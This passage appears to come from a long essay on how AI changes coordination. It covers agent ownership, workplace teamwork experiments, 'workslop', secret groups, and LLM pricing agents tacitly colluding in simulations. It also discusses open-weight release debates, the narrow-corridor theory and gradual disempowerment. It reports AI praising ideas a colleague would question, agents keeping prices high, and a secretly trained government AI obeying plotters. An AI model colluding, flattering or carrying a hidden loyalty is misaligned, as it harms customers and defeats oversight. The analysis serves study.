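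The proposal is most convincing for small, frequent and easily measured matters between people who will meet again. Krier expects agents to start with these, such as the office thermostat or chores in a shared flat. The proposal is least convincing for pollution that affects thousands of strangers, although bargaining costs are highest there today.

### Whose agent is it?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which people take from one website to another, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a website lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop's own agent may work better on the shop's site because it can use private data and special features. But it may also steer customers towards the products that earn the shop most, and the shop has no reason to make it mention cheaper competitors.

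Somebody could shop at both Walmart and Amazon using a closed agent that neither shop controls, such as one built on Anthropic's Claude. She would still depend on Anthropic, which could make a deal with one of the shops. An open-weight model on her own computer would remove that dependence, and no company would see her medical history or the most she would pay. A consumer group could also test the model thoroughly and publish a version adjusted to favour buyers.

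Krier thinks competition will protect users even without this, because people will quickly abandon an agent that serves somebody else. But they would first have to recognise bad service, which the people in Anthropic's experiment mostly failed to do. Outsiders can test a model more easily if it is published, but few people will run their own tests, and a model that fits on a home computer will usually be weaker than the one the shop uses.

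Owning an agent doesn't guarantee access to websites, which already try to exclude agents through lawsuits, terms of service and files listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. An agent on a user's own computer can get round some of these barriers by browsing as a person would. The developer of a closed agent can be sued or persuaded to respect a website's rules, but nobody can impose those rules on every copy of an open model. Open agents therefore help customers whom a dominant shop is trying to lock in, but they also help someone who sends 5,000 job applications in a night, which makes congestion harder to control at its source.

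### Do people still need a team?

AI also changes how people cooperate inside a firm. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The participants spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as coming up with ideas for new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

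| | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 6.3% higher | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 9.6% higher | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 10.2% higher | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Two people who each worked alone with AI would therefore produce two proposals, each nearly as good as the one they would have written together without it. A manager who wants many decent ideas has less reason to put them in a team. A manager who wants a single outstanding idea may still prefer a pair with AI, although the advantage over a pair without AI was small and could be due to chance.

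AI also gave people some of what they would normally get from a colleague in another department. Without it, the company's researchers tended to propose technical solutions and its commercial staff commercial ones. This difference disappeared among people who worked alone with AI. They also reported more excitement and less anxiety than people who worked alone without it.

Human partners seemed better than AI at criticising ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for pairs with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised ideas that a colleague would have questioned.

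The experiment may overstate how easily AI can replace a colleague. People in the AI groups had an hour of training with the tool, including suggested prompts. The pairs met online for one day and mostly did not know each other, so they had little shared experience. The experiment may also understate what AI can do, because the model was much weaker than current ones and most participants had little practice using it.

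In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared human and AI partners more directly. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report, each working with either another person or an AI agent. Both kinds of partner could send messages, edit text and choose pictures. Participants did not know which kind they had, though nearly everyone with an AI partner guessed correctly.

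In an experiment that paired people with either an AI or another person, those with AI partners made 50% more advertisements each. Their text was better, but their pictures were slightly worse and their advertisements resembled one another more. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally well. Some of the difference in output may have arisen because human partners both had to approve each submission. Nobody worked entirely alone, so the experiment can't show how much the AI added.

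People also sent AI partners more messages than human ones, but fewer of these were friendly or emotional and more were instructions. Human pairs who chatted more also produced more, perhaps because chatting built trust or because people who got on well did both, but people who chatted more with an AI partner produced less. People used to giving an AI orders all day may therefore need to talk differently to colleagues, although Ju and Aral did not test whether habits carry over.

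A later experiment suggests that people do not automatically work well with AI. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool but varied how they used it. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using the AI together wrote far fewer documents, and worse ones, than people who could use it as they liked. Training people to treat the AI as a thinking partner was associated with better individual work, but only among the best documents. A firm may do better to let colleagues decide when to use AI than to require them to use it together at every step.

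The Procter & Gamble and advertising experiments both used closed OpenAI models. A good open-weight model would probably have had a similar effect on the teams, so these results are about capable AI in general.

### Work that somebody else has to repair

AI can also damage teamwork by moving effort from one colleague to another. An employee who asks a model for a ten-page report may save an afternoon but take up an hour of each reader's time. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* uses "workslop" to mean AI-made work that looks finished but is unhelpful, shallow or wrong. BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,004 American desk workers in September 2025. About 40% thought they had received such work in the previous month.

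According to The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, a survey put the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to about $22 million a year.

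Much of this cost would exist without AI. Recipients said they spent nearly two hours on each case, but one of the researchers, Liebscher, says in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that this is only about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If so, AI accounts for about a sixth of the cost, or $31 a month for each person affected. Recipients estimated their own time, and they may also have blamed AI for work that a colleague did badly without it.

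The harm to trust may matter more. In the same survey, about half of recipients thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable, and 42% trusted them less. Around a third had told teammates about the work, according to Fortune (2025). This damages the sender's reputation, and an employee can't escape that by returning under a new name, as a contributor to a software project can. Firms should therefore find it easier than volunteer projects to discourage bad AI work, provided that they punish carelessness instead of AI use itself.

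Chow and colleagues describe research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who admitted using AI, even when the work was equally good. As in software projects, this gives honest people a reason to hide their use of AI, and readers then cannot tell which parts of the work need checking. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 people at Microsoft and a survey of another 1,534, argues that companies should design AI tools for those who receive the work as well as those who produce it. For example, a tool could pass on a note of which figures the sender had checked.

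Such a note would help only if the sender understood the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) warns that people may not understand a finished-looking document well enough to check it, change it or build on it. If an employee hands over a market forecast that she can't explain, her colleague has no one to ask about it.

AI can also hide what colleagues used to learn about each other from their work. A clumsy first draft shows a manager that somebody needs help, and a careful email suggests its writer can handle a difficult client. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyses 1,250 interviews with professionals, argues that AI makes these clues less informative, which weakens the everyday exchanges that sustain trust. A team may then give an important job to the wrong person, even if every document it saw was good.

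### Shared knowledge and loyalty

When a new employee asks a colleague why a machine keeps jamming, she learns the answer and who knows about machines. The colleague learns that the machine has jammed again. If she asks an AI in private, she may get the answer faster, but nobody else learns anything. In the 1980s, researchers tried to find out why some people at Bell Labs, an American research laboratory, did much better than others. As Chow and colleagues recount, the best performers had built networks of colleagues with whom they exchanged help, but were no cleverer than the rest.

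In Chow and colleagues' experiment, AI made people less inclined to ask for help, but the tasks were imagined. The researchers also cite a survey of service workers in China about their actual jobs. Those who worked more with AI sought less help from others, apparently because they felt able to cope alone. However, the survey can't rule out that people who are already independent use AI more.

Other research they describe found that people who asked AI for help felt less indebted than those who asked a colleague, and so planned to ask AI again. Owing a favour can be uncomfortable, but it also gives people a reason to help each other later, as in the repeated game. A team whose members owe each other nothing may work well until one of them needs something AI can't provide, such as cover at work while a child is sick or support against an unfair manager.

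A firm could try to preserve shared knowledge by keeping a common record of what its staff ask AI and what they learn. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers would make this easier, because the record could include trade secrets and the firm could use the record to train the model further. A shared record would also make AI use visible, and in the experiment by Chow and colleagues, visible use was associated with more willingness to ask for help. But employees who know that their manager can read every question may take the embarrassing ones to a private chatbot, and those are often the questions that would show the firm where its staff need help.

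## When does better coordination for some groups harm everyone else?

Price-fixing cartels and criminal gangs have to cooperate without the courts and public records that ordinary companies rely on. The difficulty of doing so protects everyone else, so AI that removes this difficulty can do harm even while it helps honest groups.

### Why secrecy is expensive

A secret group can't advertise for members, and each new member is another person who might talk. A gang that needs someone to move its money has to ask around, and the person it asks may be an informer. Once it has found a partner, it can't openly check his record or sue him if he cheats.

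Suppose each member of a secret group has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year, whatever the others do. A group of 50 then has a 36% chance of staying secret for the year, and a group of 10 has an 82% chance. If AI agents could do the work of 40 members, the group of 50 could shrink to 10 and more than double its chance of staying secret. The same calculation applies to people planning a coup. A charity that replaced 40 volunteers with agents would save as much labour but wouldn't gain this advantage, because it has no secret to protect.

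AI matchmaking and arbitration could also help a secret group more than one that operates openly. A charity can already advertise jobs, check references and go to court, so these tools would improve on services that mostly work, whereas a gang would get services it never had. Honest groups are far more numerous, so they might still gain more in total.

Secret groups also take risks when they use AI. A system that keeps a gang's accounts and tracks its promises creates records that prosecutors can use as evidence. Police can pose as partners, and AI lets them run many false identities at once. A company that hosts a closed model may notice what the gang is doing and report it. Running a downloaded model privately removes this last risk but not the others.

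### Pricing agents that never talk

Companies that fix prices usually have to meet or exchange messages, which creates evidence. AI may make such contact unnecessary. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two companies each used a separate GPT-4 agent to set its prices. In each of 300 rounds, the agents saw both companies' recent prices and their own sales and profits, then set new prices. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not send messages. Prices still settled above the competitive level, at which neither company could gain in a single round by changing its price alone.

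The agents set lower prices when told in their instructions that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. When the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. This suggests that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. The main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports similar experiments with an open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

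Collusion among four sellers can be much stronger with other models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four sellers and varied which models they used. All the models were cheap, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column shows how much of the extra profit available from perfect collusion the sellers captured.

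| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents earned less than they would have in a competitive market, usually because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. This hurt customers even more than it hurt the sellers. Mixing models did not reliably protect customers, since Gemini and Claude agents colluded more successfully together than either did alone. In mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to keep prices up while Claude and DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more, so a regulator that punished whichever seller raised the price would miss the sellers that profited most.

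The way a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of competitors' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised the range of prices they drew from, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Inspecting the model alone would not have been enough to predict which would happen.

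These were all simulations. The closest evidence from a real market is a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations, cited by Lee. Profit margins rose where two local competitors had both adopted the software, but not where only one had.

### Do users of the same model coordinate by accident?

In Lee's experiment, Gemini agents opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Copies of the same model, given almost identical instructions, made the same choice without anyone arranging it.

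In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by asking 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer.

| | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
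| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

Different models also matched each other more often than people did, though less often than copies of the same model did. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference. Companies might therefore coordinate in this way without knowing which software their competitors use.

However, agreeing on a price is harder than agreeing on a city, because a seller who can guess the others' price may gain by undercutting it. Similarity can help sellers arrive at the same high price, but they need another reason to keep it, such as fear of a price war. Coordinating on a high price is also harder for larger groups. Kundu and colleagues found that models told they were similar to the other players cooperated much less readily when there were more than two players.

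Users of the same open model could collude without communicating, most plausibly in markets where only a few sellers operate and can see each other's prices. Small cartels might form in many towns with two petrol stations, but a million shops running the same model would probably not form a single cartel.

Similarity between AIs can also harm the people who use them. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two employers use AI to screen the same job applicants, half of whom would be highly productive. If one AI focuses on CVs and the other on cover letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both focus on the same documents, they make the same mistakes and the figure falls to 69%.

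Most of the models in these pricing experiments were closed, so collusion between agents does not depend on open release. Open release could make collusion worse if a popular free model puts more competitors on the same software, or if a seller privately trains a copy to keep prices high. But a competition authority could download the open model and test it in a simulated market.

Closed pricing services create a different danger, because one company may see the private data of many competitors. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over this kind of information sharing. The government could bring that case against the company running the service, but when separate agents raise prices without any agreement, a court may find nothing illegal. Many jurisdictions ban only explicit agreements to coordinate prices, according to *The Computable but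 Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026).

### Armed and criminal groups

Armed groups already trade favours without sharing an ideology, as long as both sides gain. They often fail to cooperate because a meeting might expose them, because they can't verify what a partner claims, or because they don't know who would be a useful partner. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that AI could reduce all three problems. It might also help governments build networks of allied armed groups more quickly than Iran did, whose network took four decades of training, weapons and money.

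They judge it unlikely that AI-enabled coordination will make catastrophic terrorist attacks more frequent, successful or severe in the near term. Distrust, ideology and rivalry would still keep groups apart, and AI can't yet replace long relationships. As AI improves, they see "a realistic possibility" of an increase in all three. On the British government scale they use, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35% and "a realistic possibility" roughly 40 to 50%. These figures are for the chance of any increase, even a small one.

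Kempkey and colleagues have low confidence in these judgements because they know of no case in which AI has let groups coordinate with each other in a way they couldn't before. They also assume that armed groups get sufficiently capable AI, and open-weight releases are one way they could get it.

They are moderately confident about a related danger. Someone planning an attack used to need advice from other people, any of whom might inform on them. An AI adviser reduces this risk, and in the secrecy example above it shrinks the group to one person. They see a realistic possibility that this will soon lead to more attempts and more successes, and think both are likely as AI agents improve. But attackers still have to obtain materials and avoid detection, and there is little evidence that AI improved the outcome of the plots in which people used it in 2025.

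Many armed groups also hold back from indiscriminate violence because they depend on local people for recruits and supplies. If AI could do much of the recruits' work, this restraint would weaken.

### Will the good users outweigh the bad?

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they planned to make its AI available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and collectively keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would similarly stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI that was far more powerful than any other and had nothing to counteract it.

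In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argues against concentrating AI in a few companies. He warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can't meaningfully inspect, adapt or control.

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) answered Altman and Musk with a thought experiment. Idealists fear that one country will monopolise nuclear weapons, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. If a builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys half the world, so it makes no difference that most households are well-meaning.

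Alexander was more worried about carelessness than about villains. Suppose a careful researcher discovers how to build a superhuman AI and wants to spend years testing it. If she publishes her work, a careless rival can build one immediately, so the least careful person determines how soon it is built. He accepted that openness would prevent a dangerous concentration of power if AI improved slowly and people could control it. But if AI improved very suddenly or resisted correction, giving everybody a copy would not help. He also thought that governments could deal with an ordinary monopoly.

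Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, had a similar concern. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Sutskever expected that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. OpenAI did become less open, although Altman said in 2025 that he thought it had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models (Willison, 2025).

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* replies to Alexander that the first human-level AI systems would use so many resources that governments could find and stop secret projects. This may be true of training a frontier model, but someone running a finished model on a few rented chips is much harder to find.

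Alexander has since become neutral about open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could improve. Instead, improving a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so most people who download one can only use it. He estimates that the best closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers time to warn others and prepare defences.

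He also expects governments to act after the first serious harm. AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks a small attack at that earlier stage would prompt a ban. A ban could not recall models that people already had, so it would prevent a catastrophe only if the first attack involved a model much weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe.

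Alexander acknowledges that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes before a large one. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. If people attempt such attacks once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that nobody will try during that year. With an average of four attempts a year, the chance is 2%. Alexander thinks AI will make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will probably alarm governments first anyway.

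### When numbers protect people

Altman's argument depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. Good users may greatly outnumber bad ones and still fail to stop them.

Whether better coordination for some groups harms everyone else depends partly on whether an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose defenders stop 99% of 1,000 attempts. A bank can refund ten victims of card fraud, but ten successful attempts to start a deadly epidemic would be a catastrophe, and even one might be. To have even a 90% chance of stopping all 1,000, defenders would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one. People can also strengthen their software much faster than their immune systems. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, but warns that human bodies are a roughly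 fixed and very vulnerable target.

Having more defenders also helps more when they can share their work. One person who finds a flaw in curl can help protect everyone who installs the fix, so additional honest users make the others safer. But a thousand households that are wary of phone fraud do little to protect the next one unless somebody collects their warnings and passes them on. Customers of a cartel have the same difficulty, because each loses too little to justify investigating alone.

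The defenders' speed also matters. Suppose a software project publishes a fix, attackers need 10 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, and users take 30 days to install the fix. Users are then exposed for 20 days. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, the exposure falls to 2 days. But if attackers can also hit ten times as many targets a day, the total harm stays the same. A hospital that still takes 30 days to update its machines is exposed for 29 days at ten times the original rate of attack, which means about fifteen times the original harm.

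Altman's argument is therefore strongest for software flaws that one project can repair for everyone, if users install the repair quickly. It is weakest for weapons that could kill very many people in one attack, for which Alexander's bomb is the better comparison.

### Tools that favour large, open groups

Nobody can stop a secret group from running a published model. A coordination tool therefore favours groups that operate openly over secret ones only if it relies on something people can't download, such as a court, a trusted register of identities or thousands of participants willing to take part publicly.

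A system that interviews 10,000 residents and publishes a searchable record of their views would be useful to a city but dangerous for a gang to use. Arbitration also favours open groups if the winner needs a court to enforce the decision, because a cartel can't ask a judge to punish a member for lowering prices. If the arbitrator pays the winner from a deposit, arbitration works equally well for open groups and cartels.

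A matchmaking registry could accept only people with verified identities and publish the purpose of each group it brings together. This would deter criminals but also expose union organisers and dissidents. The registry's operators can't reliably tell which secret groups deserve protection.

To address price collusion, *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* suggests statistical tests of how pricing algorithms behave in use, and closer scrutiny of companies that supply several competitors. Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment in which a written ban did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. However, the agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

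A public price monitor would let millions of customers share the work of spotting a cartel, but it could also help the cartel. If it published every seller's prices as they changed, it would supply the price histories that Bichler and colleagues' agents used to keep prices high. A regulator could keep the full histories to itself and show customers only current prices, but a seller's agent could still build its own history by recording those prices every day.

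## Does open AI strengthen or weaken the state?

Societies mostly rely on the state to break up cartels, stop armed groups and enforce contracts. But a state strong enough to do this can also oppress its citizens. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson examined this problem in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, and other writers have used their theory to predict how AI will affect governments.

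### Why liberty needs a strong state and a strong society

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are free only if neither officials nor neighbours can dominate them. They call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book. Robinson told Prospect that China has a "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society, while Yemen and Lebanon have an "absent Leviathan", because society more or less dominates the state. In the "narrow corridor" between the two, the state can enforce the law, but citizens can organise well enough to control the state.

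People without a state are not free either. According to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, communities without a state often prevent violence through customs that tightly restrict how people live. Acemoglu and Robinson call these customs the "cage of norms".

A country stays in the corridor only if state and society grow stronger together. According to a Cato Institute review, a state that takes on new tasks, such as public health, gains power, so its citizens need more power to control it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. In Britain, for example, the government acquired more money and staff in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and people who had protested about local grievances began to form national associations.

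*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turns the theory into a mathematical model. An elite invests in the state's capacity, and citizens invest in their ability to organise. The two sides then compete for power, and the side with more capacity is more likely to win. Capacity becomes easier to build above a certain level. For example, a tax office that has already trained inspectors can expand more easily than a new one. A small early advantage can therefore grow until one side dominates. The state ends up most capable where the two sides are evenly matched, because an elite that has already won has less reason to keep investing in capacity.

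The theory's examples are Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. Switzerland and Montenegro both had mountains and clans, but Montenegro hardly had a state until the twentieth century. Switzerland and Prussia had inherited similar institutions, but Prussia became despotic. Three hand-picked cases can show how the theory works, but they do not test it very well.

The model implies that the same technology can help one country and harm another. Suppose state and society each have a strength score, and a country is in the corridor if the two scores differ by at most two points. Each cell gives the state's score first.

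| Starting position | AI adds 2 to the state | AI adds 2 to society |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6: outside | 5, 6: inside | 3, 8: further outside |
| 6, 6: inside | 8, 6: inside | 6, 8: inside |
| 7, 5: inside | 9, 5: outside | 7, 7: inside |

However, a balance between state and society is not enough if both are weak. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to score countries over time, and gave both state and society about 3.2 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the book classes as an absent Leviathan. The AI's scores mostly agree with the book, but this is weak support for the theory if the AI's training data included information about the book.

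### How AI could push a country either way

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They mainly discuss future AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, but some of their reasoning applies to current models.

A government can only tax or regulate what it can see. AI could analyse camera footage and payments as they come in, whereas police often look at footage only after somebody reports a crime. But AI can also help people hide their activities behind complicated companies or false identities, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than any government can follow. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between those trying to monitor activity and those trying to hide it. Digital payments have already helped both sides. Electronic payments helped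 to reduce illegal trade in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave criminals new ways to launder money.

Cheap monitoring can also make a law harsher without anybody changing it. A $200 fine costs an offender an average of $2 per offence if police catch one offence in a hundred, but $200 if cameras catch every one. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues think that enforcing every rule this strictly could be oppressive, though it might also push governments to repeal bad rules.

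Open AI could weaken the state by giving armed or wealthy groups more power relative to it. Armed groups might use AI to organise an insurgency. Wealthy neighbourhoods might buy their own AI tutors, drones and security systems, and then see less reason to pay taxes for the schools and police that everybody else needs.

A government does not become more capable just by acquiring AI. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still acted on the findings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. AI could also change whom a state can investigate. America's tax authority audits many poor families partly because simple software can check their returns, and better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

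### Hammond's "AI and Leviathan"

Samuel Hammond, one of the three authors, had already made a bolder argument in *AI and Leviathan*, a 2023 essay series from the Foundation for American Innovation. He argued that powerful AI would spread to nearly everyone, and that institutions would fail if they relied on things being slow, expensive or hard to see. He expected liberal governments to adapt more slowly than private organisations, so they would be tempted to clamp down and might fall apart if they did nothing. Hammond hoped governments would take a middle way and rebuild themselves around AI, but he didn't expect America to do so by default.

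Hammond explains why AI will spread by imagining cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. Everybody might prefer a world without them, but each person gains by having a pair. Society must then give up privacy, build thicker walls or police the glasses. So far, Hammond has been right that AI would spread, and he may have underestimated open models. He expected them to be further behind closed ones by about 2030, but in late 2026 the best are only months behind. But unlike the glasses, which work equally well for everybody, a large model is much more useful to somebody with thousands of chips.

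Hammond uses the taxi trade as the main example of an institution that failed when friction disappeared. Cities used to license taxis because passengers could not easily find a driver or judge whether the driver was honest. Apps such as Uber solved both problems with phones and ratings. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, and private platforms replaced a public commission in governing the market.

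The commission kept its authority even though the taxi trade lost most of its customers. It also licenses ride-hailing drivers, and in 2018 the city stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licences and approved a minimum rate of pay. The city could do this because a few companies ran the apps and wanted to stay in business there. Closed AI is similar in this respect, but a city that wanted to regulate a downloaded model would have no such company to deal with.

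Less friction can also make governments larger. Hammond cites a study of the United States from 1817 to 1905 that found the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to supervise. He accepts that AI could have the same effect, or could let a much smaller staff do the same work. So the argument that AI will upset existing institutions is stronger than the argument that it will shrink the state.

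Hammond expects liberal governments to fall behind partly because constitutions restrict them more than they restrict companies. For example, an American prosecutor cannot force a suspect to incriminate himself, but an employer might secretly run a recording of an employee's face through an AI lie detector. However, governments can often buy or demand data that companies have collected, so private surveillance can also strengthen the state. Autocracies have fewer legal limits to slow them down.

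The choice between clampdown and collapse is the least convincing part of the argument. Hammond points out that a few attackers in 2001 led America to adopt security measures that are still in place, and that the public overreacted. Fear of flying may have caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The example supports his view that rare misuse of AI could lead to a clampdown, but America became neither a police state nor a failed state. In a later interview, Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, Hammond said that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable and that the question was how to limit and govern it, which leaves many possibilities between the two extremes.

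### Is AI a greater threat to rulers than the internet?

Hammond also claims that widely available AI threatens regimes much more than the internet did. The Foundation for American Innovation published his argument shortly after China drafted rules requiring chatbot companies to verify their users and block content that undermined the state. Hammond reasoned that China's rulers had watched social media help bring down governments in the Arab Spring of 2011 and had tightened their own controls in response.

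That history does not show that AI will be worse for rulers. Several Arab governments survived the protests, and in the studies described earlier, the effects of mobile phones and internet access depended on the economy and on censorship. The internet helps protests mainly by helping people find each other and turn up. AI can plan a protest and write the leaflets, but people still have to attend.

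Rulers can also adapt to open AI models. Hammond himself said in the interview that China is now well adapted to them because it controls the networks through which people communicate. Chinese companies have since released most of the leading open-weight models, which would be unlikely if their government saw such models as an intolerable threat. Open AI may therefore endanger weak governments more than strong ones, as the corridor theory would predict.

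The comparison also leaves out how AI helps the ruler. A dictator could use the internet to watch his opponents, but he still needed people to read what they wrote and to arrest them.

### Rulers who need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions. This need may influence states even more than elections do. It also gives autocrats a reason to educate people, which the paper says helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

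Governments that live on oil money can pay the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people, so they have less reason to listen to the public. AI could have a similar effect. Suppose a government collects $70 billion a year in taxes on wages and $30 billion from companies. If half of all workers refused to pay, it would lose $35 billion. If AI took over much of the work, and wage taxes fell to $20 billion while company taxes rose to $80 billion, the same revolt would cost only $10 billion. The government could share the company taxes among its citizens, but they would then depend on the government for money, rather than the government depending on them.

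Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and needs 600 to clear a protest from a square. He fails if more than 400 refuse. If machines could do the work of 500 soldiers, he would need only 100 soldiers and could succeed even if 900 refused.

The same change would make coups easier. A general who wants to seize power has to persuade other officers, any of whom might warn the government. An elected president who wants to stay in office illegally needs officials to falsify records and police to arrest opponents. AI agents and military robots could do this work in place of people who would risk prison by helping. A small group could then attempt a coup with little support, especially if it alone had access to the best AI. Someone who helped train a government's AI might also secretly train it to follow their orders.

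Most of the machines that could replace soldiers and officials do not exist yet, so no ruler can run a country without people in these roles. A ruler who relied on AI would also need engineers, electricity and chips. But he would depend on far fewer people, and AI can already replace some clerks who might have leaked information, such as a list of names, to a journalist.

### Does open release restore the check?

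Open weights could give citizens some of this power back. An opposition party with a small staff could use a downloaded model to compare thousands of government contracts, and no official could order the developer to cut the party off. A court or parliament with its own copy would not have to rely on the government's AI to interpret a law or check that a budget added up.

But the government can use the same model, and usually has far more computing power. A ministry with 80,000 chips could read 10,000 times as many documents in a day as a newspaper with eight. Orwell's distinction between rifles and bombers applies here too. The newspaper can find one corrupt contract, but it can't watch the government as closely as the government can watch the country. The newspaper also still needs a judge who will act on what it finds, because a model can't arrest anyone.

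Openness also removes one possible restraint on rulers. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a secret police force, or cut it off when abuse comes to light. With open models, a dictatorship that could never have trained its own can download one and run it without permission. However, this restraint depends on the developer's independence. If a government took control of the leading AI company, or the company's managers supported a coup, closed models would give the government or the plotters an advantage that nobody else could match.

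Hammond calls open-source AI an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few large companies. But he warns that if open models help attackers before people have built defences, frightened citizens may accept the surveillance that supporters of openness fear.

Open release is a useful check on a government that still has to win elections and court cases. It protects citizens much less against a government that can ignore the results, because they then need soldiers and officials who will refuse to obey. A downloaded model might help those soldiers and officials communicate, but it cannot replace them.

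### What has AI done to courts and public offices?

So far, AI's clearest effect on the state has been more paperwork. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which requests to public bodies became more numerous or more complicated and a credible source attributed the change to AI. (This is Lewis Hammond, not the Hammond who wrote *AI and Leviathan*.) In 58 of the cases, government officials made the attribution.

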